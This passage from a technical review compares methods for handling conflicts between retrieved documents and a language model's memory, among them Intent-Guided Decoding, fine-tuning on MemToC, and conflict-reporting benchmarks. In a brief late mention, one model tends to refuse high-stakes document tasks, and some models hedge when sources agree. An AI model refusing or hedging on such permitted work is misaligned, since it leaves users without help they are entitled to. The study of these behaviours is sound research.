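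The paper describes ProbeRAG as the best method on every dataset and model, but in its results AdaCAD scores higher on SQuAD with Qwen3-8B, at 67.4 percent versus 55.7. ProbeRAG also needs an extra call to a strong model to split each document. When Llama3-8B replaced GPT-4o for this step, ProbeRAG's FaithEval score fell from 64.4 to 59.5 percent.

The larger problem is that ProbeRAG gives the document more weight when the probe detects a conflict, so a false statement gains influence because the model's memory contradicts it. The probe changes what the model attends to, but the method still assumes that $r$ is high.

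### Intent-Guided Decoding

*When Context Misleads* introduces Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD), which steers the model toward the passage or its own memory depending on the user's request. In the strict setting, the prompt tells the model to answer only from the passage. In the truth setting, the prompt warns that the passage may be misleading and asks for the factually correct answer.

IGD compares three sets of predictions. One comes from the full prompt, one from a short extract of the passage with an instruction to follow it, and one from the question alone, averaged over three wordings. Before answering, the program drafts a short answer from the extract and another from memory. It returns the memory answer at once if all of these conditions hold:

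- The two drafts differ, and the memory drafts from the three wordings mostly agree.
- The predictions from memory favour the memory answer by a factor of at least three, as an average per token.
- The predictions from the full prompt do not favour the document answer.

Otherwise the program adjusts each token of the reply:

$$p(t) \propto p_{\text{full}}(t)\left(\frac{p_{\text{doc}}(t)}{p_{\text{mem}}(t)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

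A positive $\lambda$ moves the answer toward the document and a negative one moves it toward memory. To set $\lambda$, the program estimates the chance $\rho$ that the document deserves trust:

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = \frac{\rho_0}{1-\rho_0}\times\frac{c_{\text{doc}}}{c_{\text{mem}}}, \qquad \lambda \propto 2\rho - 1$$

Here $c_{\text{doc}}$ and $c_{\text{mem}}$ measure how confident the model is in each source. The starting value $\rho_0$ is 0.9 in the strict setting and 0.3 in the truth setting. The factor $2\rho - 1$ has the same form as the one in the break-even formula, so the correction changes direction at $\rho = 1/2$. The program reduces the correction when the two sources nearly agree or when the favoured source looks unreliable.

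Suppose Lyon and Paris have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 given the full prompt, 0.90 and 0.10 given the extract, and 0.01 and 0.95 from memory. If $\lambda$ is −0.4, Paris becomes the answer, with about 79 percent of the two cities' combined probability. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, Lyon has more than 99 percent of it.

The next table compares IGD with ordinary decoding from the same prompts. Each figure is a percentage averaged over three datasets.

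| Model | True passages, truth setting: correct answers | False passages, truth setting: correct answers | False passages, strict setting: document answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7 → 82.3 | 17.3 → 65.7 | 81.7 → 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.2 → 81.4 | 30.0 → 73.9 | 82.5 → 90.1 |
| Phi-4 | 81.3 → 77.3 | 32.5 → 56.9 | 81.3 → 84.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 83.7 → 79.7 | 35.6 → 58.8 | 78.4 → 82.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.9 → 69.1 | 13.4 → 42.6 | 79.4 → 81.3 |

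IGD improves both kinds of behaviour on false passages, which a fixed steering vector cannot do. But in the truth setting, it lowers accuracy on true passages by 2 to 5 points. Based on these averages, it raises overall accuracy only if more than about 5 to 15 percent of passages are false, depending on the model. The paper's combined score weights true and false passages equally, as if half of all passages were false.

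False passages may be much rarer in ordinary search results. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators read Google results for 458 queries, most of them from datasets likely to produce conflicts. They found conflicts due to misinformation for only 5 queries. If misinformation were as rare in an operator's own search results, IGD's truth setting would probably do more harm than good.

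IGD also leaves many errors uncorrected. When the passage was false, 22.5 percent of its answers still followed the passage, compared with 57.9 percent under ordinary decoding, and about 19 percent matched neither source. Stronger correction recovered more true answers but damaged more answers that had correctly followed the passage. Extracts chosen by GPT-5 supported the answer more often than those chosen by simple word matching, yet IGD's results were slightly worse with them.

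None of the tests measures how IGD handles an accurate document that corrects a confident but outdated memory. In the truth setting, IGD could restore the outdated fact, a weakness it shares with Adaptive Regime Routing. It is also slow because each token requires predictions from five prompts.

### Estimating which source is right

Pham and Tran instead ask the operator to state $r$, and gather separate evidence about what the model has learned. The model first writes short notes that confirm, contradict or add to the supplied facts. It repeats this step six times, because its notes tend to be more consistent when they draw on facts it has learned. A small trained network then estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model drafts an answer from each source, and a selector estimates each answer's chance of being right, adjusted for the stated $r$. The selector accepts the answer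 most likely to be right only if its chance is above one half.

On GRACE, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 35.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, where the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The best existing methods scored 29.4 and 27.5. When the stated $r$ was the true share of right documents, the system beat the best existing method by up to 26 points and was never significantly worse. An operator would first have to estimate $r$, for example by checking a sample of conflicts by hand. The gains disappeared on questions whose answers the model did not know.

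A simpler approach is to fine-tune the model on examples where sometimes the document is right and sometimes the model's memory is. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemToC* with 542 factual questions and sometimes-wrong answers from software tools. Before training, four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters followed the tool 86 to 93 percent of the time when it was right, but when it was wrong and their memory was right, they kept to their memory only 6.5 to 17.1 percent of the time.

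Supervised training raised that second rate from 17.1 to 31.6 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, with almost no loss when the tool was right. In Mistral-7B the rate rose from 10.9 to 53.4 percent, but the model followed correct tools only 57.9 percent of the time, down from 86.0. By the break-even calculation, training helps Mistral overall only if the tool is right in fewer than about 60 percent of conflicts. Both models also became less likely to decline to answer when a tool reported an error.

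When the model's memory and the tool are both wrong, *MemToC* counts a reply as correct only if it rejects both answers, points out the conflict and declines to choose. The untrained models repeated the tool's wrong answer in 78 to 86 percent of these cases.

### Answers that report the disagreement

A model can also tell the user that the sources disagree. Some models do this unprompted, but steering can suppress it, as ContextFocus did with the correction about the basketball player Kyle Korver.

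In another example from Anand and colleagues, the passage says that Batman originated in France and that the official language of France is Irish. The question asks for the official language of Batman's country of origin. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B replied that France's language is French, not Irish. With steering, it answered Irish. The unsteered reply corrected the claim about France's language but accepted that Batman, an American character, originated in France, so correcting one error does not necessarily mean that a model has checked the rest of the passage.

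The usual scoring rules give no credit for such warnings. *Cited but Unused* (2026), for instance, counts a reply as following the document if it asserts the altered value, even if it also objects. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B repeated a passage's claim that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, then noted that the dates seemed "unusually high". About four fifths of the model's objections concerned ordinary years, so it was not objecting only to impossible dates.

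*Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether a model can report that a passage conflicts with its own knowledge. GPT-3.5 had to say whether there was a conflict, say whether the conflict affected a particular question, and give both the passage's answer and its own. When asked directly, it detected only 14.4 percent of the conflicting passages, although it almost never reported a conflict that was not there. A prompt that made it check the passage sentence by sentence raised detection to 72.8 percent.

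Giving both answers was harder. With a plain instruction, GPT-3.5 got both right 3.1 percent of the time. The best prompt, which separated the two sources with words such as "solely" and "disregard", raised this to 56.9 percent. GPT-4 reached 65.6 percent when it wrote down relevant knowledge first. The conflict prompt in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* also asks for the model's own answer, but the document is already in the context, so the answer the model gives from memory may reflect it.

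Cattan and colleagues studied disagreements among search results and argue that the right reply depends on why the results disagree. If some sources are outdated, the model should give the newest figure and may mention the older ones. If experts disagree, it should describe the debate neutrally. If one source is wrong, the model should ignore that source. A reply that gave both the right and the wrong release date for a season of *Prison Break* therefore counted as a failure.

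With an ordinary prompt, the models replied appropriately 59 to 68 percent of the time. Telling them the type of conflict raised this by 24 points on average, so they could write suitable replies but often misjudged the situation. Asking them to identify the type themselves before replying raised it by 9 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, this extra step raised the score on disputed questions from 36.2 to 73.3 percent but lowered it from 78.4 to 74.7 percent where the sources agreed. The models often hedged even when there was nothing to dispute. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on six kinds of disagreement within supplied texts and found that they still handled them poorly.

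Newer tests with user-supplied documents also score how the model reports a conflict. Luo and colleagues record whether the model carries out the task, flags the false claim, corrects it, separates the document's claims from its own, and lets the reader check them. They also vary the stakes, from a personal blog to an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse high-stakes tasks, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error. None of the five models became consistently more cautious as the stakes rose.

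### The operator's judgement and the user's protection

One position is that a model should follow documents its operator vouches for. Anand and colleagues defend this for systems whose documents change more often than the model is retrained. If a company changed its refund policy last week, the model's memory of the old policy is out of date, and an objection based on it would only confuse customers. The operator can also correct a wrong document, but usually cannot inspect or correct the model's memory. And some questions are about the text itself, such as when an editor asks what a manuscript claims.

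Those who take the opposing position point out that readers may not have chosen the documents or even seen them. Pham and Tran give the example of a search engine that in 2024 advised people to put glue in pizza sauce because it had retrieved a joke from a forum. The answer was faithful to its source but could have hurt someone. Luo and colleagues consider a user who supplies a document without knowing it is false. The user has asked the model to rely on the document, but would presumably want to know about the error.

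Much of this dispute depends on whether anyone has checked the documents. An operator can vouch for a maintained policy database but can hardly vouch for the open web. Wang and colleagues likewise favour the document when facts need updating and memory when someone may have tampered with the text, but they would still give users both answers and let them decide. In *MemToC*, two annotators judged 100 conflicts without knowing which source was right, and they also generally preferred replies that mentioned the disagreement.

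The model has strong reason to follow the operator on which answer to give, but weaker reason to hide that its memory disagrees with the document. It can give the document's answer first and add a short note about the disagreement, unless another program needs the answer alone. Users would learn to ignore these notes if they appeared too often. If the model objects in every conflict, nine in ten objections will be mistaken when the document is right in 90 percent of conflicts, but only three in ten when it is right in 30 percent.

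The wording of the note therefore matters, because "The passage is wrong" is false whenever the model's memory is out of date. A note such as "The passage says Lyon, but my training data suggest Paris" is accurate whichever source is right, and it shows the user what to check.
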